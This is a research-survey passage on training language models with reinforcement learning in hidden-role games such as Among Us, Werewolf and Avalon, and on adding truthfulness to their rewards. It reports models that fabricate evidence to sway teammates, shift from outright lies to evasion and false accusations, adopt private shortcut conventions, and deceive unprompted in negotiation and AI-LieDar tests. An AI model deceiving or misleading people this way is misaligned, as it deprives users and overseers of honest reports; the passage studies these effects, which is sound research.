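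Adding the listening loss raised the win rate sharply again. Adding the speaking reward raised it a little more, to about twice the win rate with game reward alone. The speaking reward may not explain this last gain, because the two versions also gave the listening loss different weights. To keep training stable, Sarkar and colleagues set the weight to 3.0 in the full method and only 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward.

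The listening loss alone raised accuracy from 20% to 62% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 15% to 60% for a model with 169 million parameters, and from 22% to 65% for one with 7 billion. During this training, the players moved at random and untrained models wrote the messages, which were often unfocused role-play. So the models probably learned to spot the imposter mostly from what they saw in the rooms. The imposters' messages may have helped too, since in one published discussion the imposter says it hopes "to remain the Imposter".

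Sarkar and colleagues argue that better listening also improved the models' messages, because models that weren't rewarded for speaking still shared their suspicions. This is plausible, but better voting alone would also raise the win rate. To separate the two effects, researchers could adapt the experiment with copies of Cicero by replacing the crewmates' messages with random ones from other games and measuring how far the win rate falls.

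The doubling also came against a weak imposter, a model that had only listening training and had never learned which moves work. The team therefore ran several rounds of self-play, training new imposters and new crewmates, each against the latest version of the other side. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the training run. Crewmates from the first round already held up fairly well against imposters trained to beat them, so their success did not depend entirely on one bad opponent.

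The trained imposters learned to accuse others in the same style the crewmates used. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support whatever the others claimed, which sometimes helped the imposter. Supporting others' claims is reasonable when most speakers are honest teammates, but a simple rule such as "believe accusations" would produce the same behavior.

The crewmates also handled some changes to the game. They had trained only in games with four crewmates, and they won more often when the researchers added more, as expected, since a larger crew can survive a wrong vote. Giving each crewmate more tasks made winning harder for every version of the model. The ranking of the training methods stayed mostly the same across these changes. Because these are all variations on one game, they provide little evidence about whether the skill would carry over to another.

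### Silence, gibberish and other shortcuts

When all the crewmates learned at the same time, they sometimes settled on sending blank lines and voting out whoever spoke, since only the imposter did. In another version, they all waited in the starting room and voted out the player who left it. Both conventions won nearly every game in the first round of self-play, but either would fail once the imposter learned to copy the crew.

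The speaking reward doesn't rule this out. Suppose a listener suspects three players equally and knows that crewmates never speak. When the first player stays silent, the listener clears that player, and the probability it assigns to the real imposter rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A second player's silence raises it to 1. Each blank message moves the listener closer to the truth and earns its sender points, just as testimony would. The listener's beliefs are correct, but they depend on a convention that nobody outside the crew shares.

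To prevent these conventions, the team froze one crewmate, so that it kept its listening-only training and never learned any new conventions. The others had to play in a way that worked with a teammate who didn't know their habits. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had frozen one of two negotiating agents in *Deal or No Deal?* for much the same reason, after finding that updating both led them away from human language.

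As with GameTalk's fixed opponent, the learner may adapt specifically to its frozen partner. Lewis and colleagues trained a negotiator against a fixed model, and it averaged 7.1 points to that model's 4.2. With people, it averaged only 4.3, while a negotiator trained only to imitate humans averaged 4.7. The difference was partly because the first negotiator closed fewer deals. Sarkar and colleagues did not test their crewmates with people, so the crewmates may have the same weakness.

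Another failure was drift out of English. If the KL penalty was too weak, every model trained by reinforcement learning began to output random tokens in discussions after a few iterations, and its play stopped improving. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved that a reward for correct final answers puts no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can move from human language, while supervised fine-tuning does. Their result concerns private reasoning, but it helps explain the drift in Among Us, where the game reward depends on who won and not on the words used.

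They also proved that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, but not by how much. In practice, however, the Among Us models needed the drift penalty to keep improving, because a message is useful only if someone understands it and a frozen teammate can't learn a new language.

The models also began to put game moves into their messages. Each move, such as "go north", had its own token, and rewarding good moves made these tokens more likely everywhere, including during discussions. The team fixed this by also training the models to predict the next observation from the game, such as who would be in the room. This preserved the models' ability to write ordinary text, but it also made their messages look more like observations, which affects how to interpret the evidence in them.

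### Evidence that nobody saw

After training, the crewmates sent much more focused messages. They often named the imposter directly, and sometimes gave what looked like supporting evidence, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" when the body was in that room. But Sarkar and colleagues found that the crewmates often made up this evidence, saying whatever was most likely to get the right player ejected.

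In one published discussion, an accusation succeeds even though its evidence makes no sense. Purple is dead and Red is the imposter, but Green says that Red killed Blue, who is alive and taking part in the discussion. Blue then says it believes Red is the imposter, and the crew votes Red out and wins.

A small calculation shows why the speaking reward can encourage this. Suppose a listener suspects three players equally, and a confident accusation raises its belief in the accused from 1/3 to 2/3, taking equally from the other two. A correct accusation then earns the speaker 1/3 of a point and a wrong one costs 1/6. If the accusation is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

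$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{1-p}{6} = \frac{3p-1}{6}$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above 1/3, so a crewmate whose hunch is slightly better than an even guess among the three can gain by sounding certain. Admitting that it is a hunch would probably change the listener's belief less and earn a smaller reward.

The listening loss only partly limits the damage. If accusations backed by a supposed sighting are right 70% of the time, the loss trains listeners to assign them a probability of about 70%, whether or not anyone saw anything. The listeners' beliefs can stay accurate on average, but when guessers and witnesses use the same words, listeners can no longer tell an accusation that is 95% likely to be right from one that is 40% likely.

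The reward may not be the only cause of the false claims. Both crewmates and imposters made unsupported claims, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest that such small models might be bad at recalling what they saw. Training the models to predict observations could also have contributed. A model that has learned to write lines about players leaving rooms may produce one in a discussion because such lines are common in the game. Counting false claims with and without the speaking reward would show how much the reward adds, but nobody has published such a count for these models.

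Rewards have led agents to deceive without anyone asking for it in at least one earlier study. Lewis and colleagues' agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so they could give it up later as a concession. Those agents were misleading a rival, whereas the crewmates misled their own teammates into a correct vote. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game and propose training for truthfulness as well. That would require a signal that depends on what the speaker actually saw.

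### What "belief" means here

On their poster, Sarkar and colleagues call the probability of voting for the true imposter a "belief" proxy. The quotation marks are appropriate because the survey answer is the same output that the model uses to vote, so a crewmate who votes with the majority for tactical reasons would count as believing the majority. Using the same output for both does avoid the mismatch in the poker experiments, where models stated one belief and acted on another.

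With that caveat, the survey measures first-order beliefs about a hidden fact. Identifying a murderer from who was in which room depends more on evidence about events than on reasoning about other players' minds. It can involve theory of mind, for example if a crewmate asks why someone would lie about where they were, but the listening loss rewards a correct answer however the model reached it.

Some of the listeners' reactions look like cue rules. Naming a player generally made the others more likely to vote against that player. On their project page, Sarkar and colleagues show a discussion in which a crewmate says that Player 4 and Player 0 are both innocent, but then votes against Player 4. They take this as a sign that naming a player raises suspicion even when the message is positive. In another discussion, Red and Yellow each claim to be Player Orange while trying to get Orange ejected,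 and they succeed. A few examples can't establish how common such reactions are, but researchers could easily check by giving the same listener either "Green is the imposter" or "Green is not the imposter" and comparing its survey answers afterwards. If both messages raise its suspicion of Green, the listener is reacting to the name.

Speaking could involve second-order beliefs, since a good speaker would consider what each listener already thinks. However, the speaker is never trained to predict this. The software calculates the reward from the listeners' beliefs, and the speaker learns only which messages tended to score well. Oguntola and colleagues' reward is based directly on second-order beliefs, while a speaker can earn the belief-change reward with phrases that work on most listeners.

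Among Us could be used for a version of the goggles test, because every crewmate knows from experience that it sees nothing while working on a task. If Blue says it was working on a task in the room where the murder took place, a speaker that applied its own experience to Blue would realise that Blue missed the murder, despite standing next to the killer, and needs to hear who did it. If Blue had only been waiting in the room, it would already know. To show that the speaker was doing more than following a learned rule, the researchers would have to keep such cases out of training. They would probably also need a more capable model, since the current model's crewmates forget which player they are.

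Later work has developed the two halves of the method in different ways. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) dropped the true answer as the target and rewarded messages for making the next player's reply more favourable to the speaker. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained reading other players and influencing them as separate skills.

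## Hidden-role games: rewarding only the win, or rewarding reading and influence

Two studies from late 2026 disagree about whether a language model can learn hidden-role games from wins and losses alone. In October, Zhang and colleagues reported that rewarding wins is an unreliable way to teach these games, while rewarding correct guesses about other players' roles works well. In November, He, Li and colleagues reported in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* that rewarding wins is enough once a model has learned to imitate winning players. Their small model's win rate rose from 33% to 81%. The results conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because the second team made it much easier for training to identify the choices that led to a win.

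### Earlier Werewolf agents

One early approach left the language model unchanged. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, found that GPT-4 correctly explained the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors in all 100 games but still chose rock too often. In their Werewolf agent, the language model guesses each player's role, rates how reliable each player is, and writes several candidate messages. A small network trained by reinforcement learning then picks one.

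Playing with six people, the agent won 36% of its games as a villager and 67% as a werewolf, about the same as a human in that seat (38% and 66%). The role guesses seem to help the agent win as a villager. One version had neither the trained network nor the varied candidates, and removing its role guesses as well cut its villager win rate against copies of the full agent from 22% to 16%.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, did train the language model, by a roundabout route. Llama-3-8B played against itself, and software grouped its messages by meaning, so that each group stood for a strategy such as claiming to be the Seer (a villager who can check one player's role each night). This turned free conversation into a game with a short list of moves, which a method from poker could then solve. The method, counterfactual regret minimisation,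 keeps a running total for each move $a$:

$$R_t(a) = R_{t-1}(a) + u_t(a) - u_t(\sigma_t)$$

Here $u_t(a)$ is the result of choosing $a$ and $u_t(\sigma_t)$ is the result of the current strategy, so the total grows when $a$ would have done better. Further training then made the model favour the same kinds of message as the solution, and the cycle repeated. In the first round, one group of werewolf messages contained admissions of being a werewolf. These disappeared, and invented Seer reports replaced them.

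This is close to the equilibrium explanation of good play, because the method calculates how often to use each kind of message without modelling a particular listener. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) used a simpler signal, training on individual responses from games between several models.

### Six games with a reward for winning

Zhang and colleagues trained one player at a time in six hidden-role games while fixed models played the other seats. The trained player's role changed from game to game, and the player received 1 point if its side won and 0 if it lost.

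Secret Hitler, where players elect governments that pass policies, gave the best result, ending at an average reward of about 0.63. Avalon rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Werewolf peaked near 0.88 but ended near 0.38, and the other three games showed no lasting improvement. Zhang and colleagues blame the reward. As in Among Us, a player can vote correctly and still lose.

That is a real problem, but the peak and low finish in Werewolf may be due to chance rather than the model learning the game and then forgetting it. The peaks and end points reported for Werewolf, Secret Hitler, Spyfall and Deception all round to eighths, as they would if each point averaged eight games. A player with a constant 60% chance of winning would win at least seven of eight games about one time in nine, and three or fewer about one time in six. If so, the experiment shows that the training didn't produce a clear gain,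 but gives little evidence about whether it ever came close.

### Rewarding correct guesses about roles

Results were better when training rewarded the model for naming the hidden roles after reading part of a game. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at assigning Avalon players to teams rose from 0.55 to 0.78, and its score for identifying the werewolves in Werewolf rose from 0.46 to 0.65. Three other models improved in both games. Four repeat runs in Werewolf improved by 15 to 36 percentage points.

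A simple baseline for the Avalon scores is to call every player good, which is right for three of five players (0.60) in the standard five-player game and four of six (0.67) in the six-player game. Apart from Qwen2.5-7B, the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.71, so they may not have done much better than this baseline. Zhang and colleagues saw a version of this problem with DeepSeek-7B, which in early runs got better at identifying either traitors or good players at the expense of the other. They label its Avalon curve a placeholder until a more stable run finishes, so it shouldn't count as a result.

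Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy over the course of a game is more convincing. Before training, its accuracy fell as evidence came in, from 0.58 at the first Avalon mission to 0.48 at the second and 0.41 at the third. After training, it was 0.71, 0.85 and 0.80. A model that had only learned how many traitors to expect would do equally well at every mission, so the trained model must be using the votes and mission results. It may use simple rules, such as suspecting anyone who went on a failed mission, which is sound reasoning in Avalon but requires little thought about what other players believe.

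### The Assassin

In Avalon, rewarding a model only for winning worked well for one role, the Assassin. Merlin, a good player, knows who the traitors are. If the good side completes its missions, the Assassin, a traitor, gets one guess at Merlin's identity, and a correct guess wins the game for the traitors. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that always played the Assassin and rewarded it only for winning. They did the same for three other roles (Merlin, ordinary good player and ordinary traitor), but only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily.

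Its messages also became much shorter. During the missions it mostly agreed with whatever the others said, and it focused on the final guess instead. This fits the explanation about credit, because when one decision settles many of the games, a win is good evidence that the decision was right.

It is less clear whether the Assassin learned to reason about Merlin's knowledge. In principle the role requires this, because the Assassin has to find the good player who acts as if they know too much. But the other players were fixed models, and the Assassin may have learned to spot an obvious habit that one of them had when playing Merlin, such as being the first to accuse a traitor. The published curves show how often the Assassin's side won, not how often or how the Assassin identified Merlin. Replacing the model that plays Merlin would be a simple test.

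### Rewarding changes in votes

Zhang and colleagues tried two rewards for influence. They tested the first in One Night Werewolf, which has a single night and a single vote. The trained model played the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf escapes. The Minion chose an innocent target and received a higher reward when the others voted for that target and not for the Werewolf.

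The share of votes cast for the Minion's target rose for every model, by 29 points for DeepSeek-7B, 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and only 2 for Qwen3-4B. Part of the gain may come from reading the group well rather than persuading it, because the Minion picks its own target and can score well by naming someone the group already suspects.

The second design deals with this by having the players vote twice. In Avalon, the other players first vote on a proposed team without hearing from the trained model. They then read one message from it and vote again. If one of four players approves the team at first and three approve it afterwards, a message in favour has shifted half the votes. The reward depends partly on this shift and partly on whether the final vote goes the intended way. After training, all five models got the intended result 11 to 21 percentage points more often, and their messages also shifted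 votes in the intended direction.

Like the Among Us reward, this one doesn't depend on why a message worked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have succeeded through evidence, confidence, repetition or a weakness of the particular listeners.

### Training both skills in full games

For full games, Zhang and colleagues combined the two skills. One model played every member of a side, and its reward was

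$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{influence}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{events}} - \lambda_4 P_{\text{format}} - \lambda_5 P_{\text{leak}}$$

The reading term compares the suspects a player privately names with the true list. If the werewolves are Ana and Ben and the player names Ana and Carl, the score is 0.5. The influence term measures whether other players' later decisions move towards the goal the speaker privately stated. The events term covers useful steps such as voting out a werewolf. Penalties apply to unreadable output and to revealing secret information in public.

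The villagers' win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10% to at least 95% with nine players. In Avalon, the trained side's win rate rose from almost zero to between 65% and 75%. The nine-player villagers also won 72% to 96% of their games against nine different models playing the werewolves, so they had learned more than the habits of one opponent.

These are large gains, but it's hard to say which part of the reward produced them. The formula rewards voting out werewolves, which is how villagers win, though it doesn't reward winning itself. Zhang and colleagues report no run without the events term and no matching run that rewards only winning, though they mention that a win-only reward was unstable in preliminary runs. The earlier win-only experiments trained a single player in changing roles, so they are not a fair comparison.

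The influence score is also weaker evidence of persuasive skill when one model plays the whole side, because many of the players who follow a suggestion are copies of the speaker. A shared habit of voting for whoever the first speaker names would raise the score.

A smaller experiment prompted models without training them. Asking them both to state their beliefs and to plan how to influence other players raised the villagers' win rate by 3 to 13 points. Asking Qwen3-4B only to plan its influence cut its win rate from 21% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasion without sound beliefs spreads mistaken suspicions. This is plausible, but they don't report the number of games, and if there were 100 per condition, the drop could be due to chance.

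Blinded raters also preferred the trained villagers' games, scoring them 2.5 out of 5 overall, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model's. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited people, but they also check for overlap between a "scalable evaluator" and one of the opponents, Qwen3.7-Plus, which suggests that a language model supplied many of the scores.

### Rewarding the win after imitation

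The November study takes its games from a collection of 22 that *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) built to compare models. The *SocialGym* tournament shows that small models are weak before training. When playing as a villager in Werewolf, GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its daytime votes against a werewolf, while the four smallest models, including Qwen3-4B, were not reliably better than chance.

The tournament also suggests that finding hidden players and playing as one are separate skills. In Resistance, a simpler relative of Avalon, GPT-5-mini was the best of ten models at finding the spies but only average as a spy. Ratings in hidden-role games correlated strongly with scores on two theory-of-mind tests (0.90 and 0.87), but almost as strongly with scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning (0.81 and 0.76). The ten models differed widely in ability, so these correlations mostly reflect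 stronger models doing better at both the games and the tests.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three of the games:

- **Werewolf**, with two werewolves and four villagers.
- **Undercover**, where two players have a slightly different secret word from the rest and everyone describes their own word.
- **Insider**, where one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess.

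They kept three more games for testing: Spyfall, Chameleon and Resistance. In Spyfall, a spy has to hide that they don't know the location everyone else knows. Chameleon works the same way with a secret word.

The model first learned to imitate the winners of 292 games played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for winning and penalized it for output that the game couldn't read. The model played one seat, with frozen copies from the imitation stage as teammates and the much stronger Gemma-3-27B on the other side. Each update used 36 starting positions, each played eight times, and GRPO compared results only among games with the same starting position.

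For testing, the model played every seat on its side against Gemma-3-27B.

| | Wins in trained games | Wins in held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With strategy notes written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates on winning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, for comparison | 64.4% | 56.1% |

The gain in the trained games is reproducible. A second run reached 81.4%, and ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 75%. Models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters also finished above 80%.

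The gain in the held-out games is much less certain. The 54.4% comes from the best checkpoint of the main run, which the researchers picked using the held-out games. At the same point, the second run scored 38.1%, slightly below the imitation stage. The ten lighter runs, which had no such selection, ended at 45.8% on average. A gain of about 6 points is therefore a better estimate than 15.

### Why the two studies disagree

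He and colleagues' approach differed from the October experiments in several ways, and their comparisons help narrow down which mattered. They also trained the model in every seat of one team, and in self-play on both teams. In all three setups, the win rate in the trained games rose from 57% to about 68% within 60 updates, so the model needed neither frozen teammates nor a stronger opponent to start learning from wins. Both helped later, since self-play broke down near update 90 and whole-team training stalled at about 47% in the held-out games.

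All three arrangements began with imitation, which probably matters a lot. A model that votes at random wins or loses mainly because of the other players, so its wins show almost nothing about its votes. Imitation raised the share of Qwen3-4B's votes that hit a hidden player from 41% to 63% in the trained games and cut incoherent speech from 17% to 5%. But He and colleagues did not try rewarding wins without imitation first, so its importance to that reward is still a guess.

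Repeating each deal should also help, because some roles win more often than others. Suppose a model plays four games as a werewolf and wins three, then plays four as a villager and wins one. Normalizing across all eight results gives every win an advantage of +1. Normalizing within each role instead gives the villager's win +1.73 and each werewolf win +0.58, so the less expected win has more weight in the update. Zhang and colleagues compared games from "the same or comparable" conditions, so they may or may not have compared results within each role.

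Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, also found that rewarding wins worked only when combined with imitation. One Qwen3-4B model played every role in Werewolf. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1, or 0.75 if they were eliminated early. In self-play one side always wins, so some players are rewarded even when the game is full of nonsense.

The researchers therefore started training with games played by human experts, stopped training when quality fell, and had GPT-5 check whether each message made sense. Their update divided credit among turns and then among words, so they could set the reward for a bad turn to zero. Training failed without these measures, but with them the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

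Because of the GPT-5 check, the reward does not depend only on winning. Jiang and colleagues also report that werewolves who survived to the end concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those voted out. This difference between survivors and those voted out doesn't show that training taught the model to conceal its identity.

A negotiation experiment gives another reason to look closely at gains from self-play. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used the game from Lewis and colleagues' *Deal or No Deal?*, in which two players with private values divide some books, hats and balls. Each then submits a private proposal, and both score zero unless the proposals fit together. If a player's items are worth $X$ to that player and the partner's are worth $Y$ to the partner, the reward was

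$$R = X + \lambda Y$$

with $\lambda = 0$ for the ordinary game, 1 for full cooperation and −1 for strict competition. GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself in each round, then trained on the dialogues with above-average scores.

After up to ten rounds of training, the model's average score with human partners rose from 0.8 to 4.9 in the ordinary game and from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative one. Almost all of the improvement came from reaching valid agreements. When ordinary games with people ended in a deal, scores did not rise with training. The model learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but it did not get better at negotiating.

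Under strict competition, self-play led the model to propose what the *other* player should get instead of its own share. This convention works between two copies of the model. If they agree that one takes the books and the other the hat, and both reverse their proposals, each item is still claimed once and the deal goes through. But a human partner proposes their own share, so both proposals name the same item and the deal fails. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended this way, without an agreement.

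This can't fully explain He and colleagues' gains, because imitation had already taught most of the formatting before the win rate rose another 24 points against an outside opponent.

### What the villagers learned and what the werewolves learned

Games against Qwen3.8-27B, which never appeared in training, give the clearest evidence of what the model learned. The table covers all six games. The hidden side is the secret minority, such as the werewolves.

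| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped the majority side equally against both opponents, but it helped the hidden side only against the opponent it had trained against, which suggests that the hidden side had fit its play to that opponent.

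But success against a new opponent doesn't prove that the majority side reasons about beliefs. In Werewolf, the majority side mainly got better at coordinating. The Seer announced what it had learned more often, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. In 37 of 60 games, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those games.

In one of these games, the Seer says it seems suspicious that Kathleen and Laura are pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three villagers repeat the speech almost word for word, including Shirley, who refers to herself by name. They vote out Kathleen, who is a werewolf. A rule such as "repeat the Seer's accusation and vote the same way" would produce this behavior, and it would work against any opponent that doesn't interfere. A good test would be a werewolf that claims to be the Seer before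 the real one speaks. Only villagers who consider why someone would make that claim, rather than copying the first accusation, would have a chance of resisting.

The model also relied on simple habits when it played the hidden side in the held-out games. As spies in Resistance, it sabotaged 98% of its missions and won 52 of 60 games against Gemma-3-27B. A stronger opponent would probably exploit this. In the earlier tournament study, He, Zhou and Sap had GPT-5-mini write itself a strategy guide, under which spies were to sabotage every mission that included both of them. The two sabotage cards exposed both spies, who won 2% of their games against another copy of GPT-5-mini.

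Chameleon may have been easy for a different reason. A Chameleon who gets caught can still win by naming the secret word, and the trained model did so 92% of the time. In the tournament, even GPT-5-mini, which never gave the word away as a clue, revealed it during the discussion in 70% of games. The prompt did not warn players that the Chameleon could read what they wrote. If Gemma-3-27B also revealed the word in discussion, the trained model only had to find it there.

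Longer training made the held-out results worse. Between updates 180 and 240, the win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in the trained games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in the held-out games. The spies sabotaged only 60% of missions and won 27 games. Caught Chameleons named the right word 37% of the time. One of them had correctly guessed "rabbit" at update 180. On the same deal at update 240, it said it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed "moo", its own clue. More practice at similar games should not erase a skill at working out what others know, so much of the held-out success probably depended on something more fragile.

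### Fewer false statements, more false accusations

The reward also changed how the model deceived others. He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the speeches without showing it which stage of training they came from. After imitation, the hidden side accused a player it knew to be innocent in 22% of its speeches. This share rose to 34% after 180 updates and 40% after 240. Over the same period, knowingly false statements of fact fell from 13% to 7%, excluding Undercover, where hidden players routinely describe a word that isn't theirs.

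This makes sense as a way to win. Players can check the record if a werewolf falsely claims that Ana voted for Ben, but they can't disprove a statement that Ana seems suspicious. A player with theory of mind might choose the second statement after considering what the listeners can verify. But reinforcement learning would lead to the same choice without any such reasoning if making false claims led to more losses.

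A similar change appeared outside the games. AI-LieDar is a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product it is selling. GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the answers in 290 conversations. A partial lie here means concealing the problem or answering evasively.

| | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
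| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Imitating winners made the model more truthful, perhaps because it was copying stronger models that were more candid. The reward for winning then reduced outright falsification by another 16 points, but the share of truthful answers did not rise because the model now avoided the subject instead of denying the fault. Counting only false statements would make this change look like an improvement in honesty.

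## Adding truthfulness to the reward

A model can mislead without saying anything false, as He and colleagues' evasive model did, so anyone adding truthfulness to a reward has to decide which kind to include. There are at least four kinds, any of which can hold while another fails: literally true statements, honest reports of what the speaker believes, kept promises, and accurate beliefs in the listener.

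| | Statement true | Speaker honest | Promise kept | Listener better informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A villager sincerely accuses Ben, who is innocent | No | Yes | – | No |
| A crewmate invents a sighting of the real imposter | No | No | – | Yes |
| A werewolf truthfully says it voted against another werewolf, and so looks innocent | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| France promises support while planning to attack, then changes its mind and gives the support | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

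Cicero sometimes did the opposite of France in this table, breaking promises that had been honest when it made them.

Game software records roles, votes and orders, so it can check statements about them and compare promises with later moves. It can also survey listeners, as in Among Us. It has no record of what a speaker believes, so honest reporting is the hardest of the four to reward, although it is probably closest to what most people mean by honesty. A check for false statements catches only one of the three kinds of deception listed in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is falsifying a claim. It misses hiding information and speaking in a way that invites a wrong belief.

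### How often models deceive without being told to

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models choose a move, send the other player a message, and then wait for that player to choose. One of the games was Matching Pennies, a two-move relative of rock-paper-scissors. The models that lied most announced the wrong move in about half of their trials. Eleven of the 18 lied more often in this game than in one where every outcome paid zero. Eleven also lied more when the message could still affect the other player's choice than when it came too late to do so. Adding the line "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced lying in eight models.

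We would expect a rational player to lie half the time when facing another rational player. If a speaker always lied, the listener could reverse every announcement, but the listener learns nothing from a speaker that lies half the time. However, a model that picked its message at random would also lie half the time, and Taylor and Bergen say they would need much stronger evidence to credit the models with this reasoning.

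More recent models also deceive without instructions. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages and competing agents in 21.65%. The competing agents talked less and hoarded resources, so their lower rate did not mean they were more honest. In 61–93% of the rounds where agents planned a deception in advance, they withheld information and sent no deceptive message, so counting false messages would miss most of the planned deception.

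Explicit permission to lie also changes the kinds of lies agents tell. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a game about armies and a shared environment made false declarations about their next attack even without permission. Permission mainly led to more bluffs and diversions, not more direct betrayals.

Training for results alone can make models less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bargained over groceries and GPT-5.2 rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against their own interest), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's price limit and the other side did not know theirs. Training Qwen3-8B purely on profit lowered its honesty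 score by 0.35 when it trained as the buyer and by up to 0.72 when it trained as the seller.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and left only the price offers, the trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared, so that advantage had depended on the messages. The trained seller still pushed prices up through aggressive offers, but it closed far fewer deals.

Cheap talk can also make agents more predictable. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that small models changed their move between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. But this rate measures how often agents repeated their moves, not whether they did what they had said they would.

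### What a lie has to cost

The simplest way to add truthfulness is to mix it with the ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{game}} + \lambda T$$

Here $T$ is a truthfulness score and $\lambda$ is its weight. Suppose $T$ is −1 when a checker flags a message as a lie and 0 otherwise, and a win is worth 1. A lie that raises the chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.55 then adds 0.15 to the expected reward before the penalty. With a perfect checker, any $\lambda$ above 0.15 makes the penalty larger than this gain.

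Real checkers miss some lies and flag some honest messages. If the checker flags lies with probability $q$ and honest messages with probability $f$, the condition becomes

$$\lambda (q - f) > 0.15$$

With $q = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, the weight has to exceed 0.30. If the checker flags honest messages as often as lies, no weight is large enough.

A very large weight also discourages honest messages, because false alarms penalize them. With $\lambda = 1$ and $f = 0.1$, sending an honest message reduces the reward by 0.1 on average, so the player should stay silent unless the message raises its chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Shi and colleagues' agents often deceived by withholding information, so a penalty that encourages silence may not make a model much more honest.

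### Scoring an uncertain report

A checker of this kind can't do much with uncertainty. If a player says that Ben is the werewolf with probability 0.7, neither answer proves that the player lied. A proper scoring rule solves this by paying for the report once the truth is known, in such a way that the player's real belief has the best expected score. The Brier score, for example, is $-(r - x)^2$, where $r$ is the reported probability and $x$ is 1 if Ben is a werewolf and 0 if not. A player whose real belief is $p$ expects

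$$-p(1-r)^2 - (1-p)r^2 = -p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

The player can't change the first term on the right, and the second is best when $r = p$. If the player's real belief is 0.7, reporting 0.9 worsens the score by 0.04 on average. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, also rewards reporting the real belief, and the same exaggeration worsens it by 0.15 on average. The listening loss in Among Us is a log score with its sign reversed. Other players never see the survey answers, so a crewmate gains nothing by misreporting its beliefs there.

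This stops working when the speaker has a stake in what listeners do. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. A weather forecaster related to the hall's owner has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

In Werewolf, suppose the villagers will exile Ben if the speaker reports at least 0.8, and that the exile is worth $B$ to the speaker whether or not Ben is guilty. A speaker who believes 0.7 loses only 0.01 of Brier score by reporting 0.8, so even a small stake makes the lie worthwhile. If we multiply the score by $\lambda$, exaggerating still pays whenever

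$$0.8 - p < \sqrt{B/\lambda}$$

With $B = 0.15$ and $\lambda = 15$, this covers every belief between 0.7 and 0.8. A larger weight narrows the range but never eliminates it.

Boutilier restores honesty by paying the expert the proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the resulting decision, so that the expert's total reward is just the score. This requires knowing the expert's stake in the decision, although rough knowledge still limits how far the expert will misreport. In a hidden-role game, the same subtraction would cancel the reward for swaying a vote, and swaying votes is much of what the players are there to learn.

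### Truthful self-play

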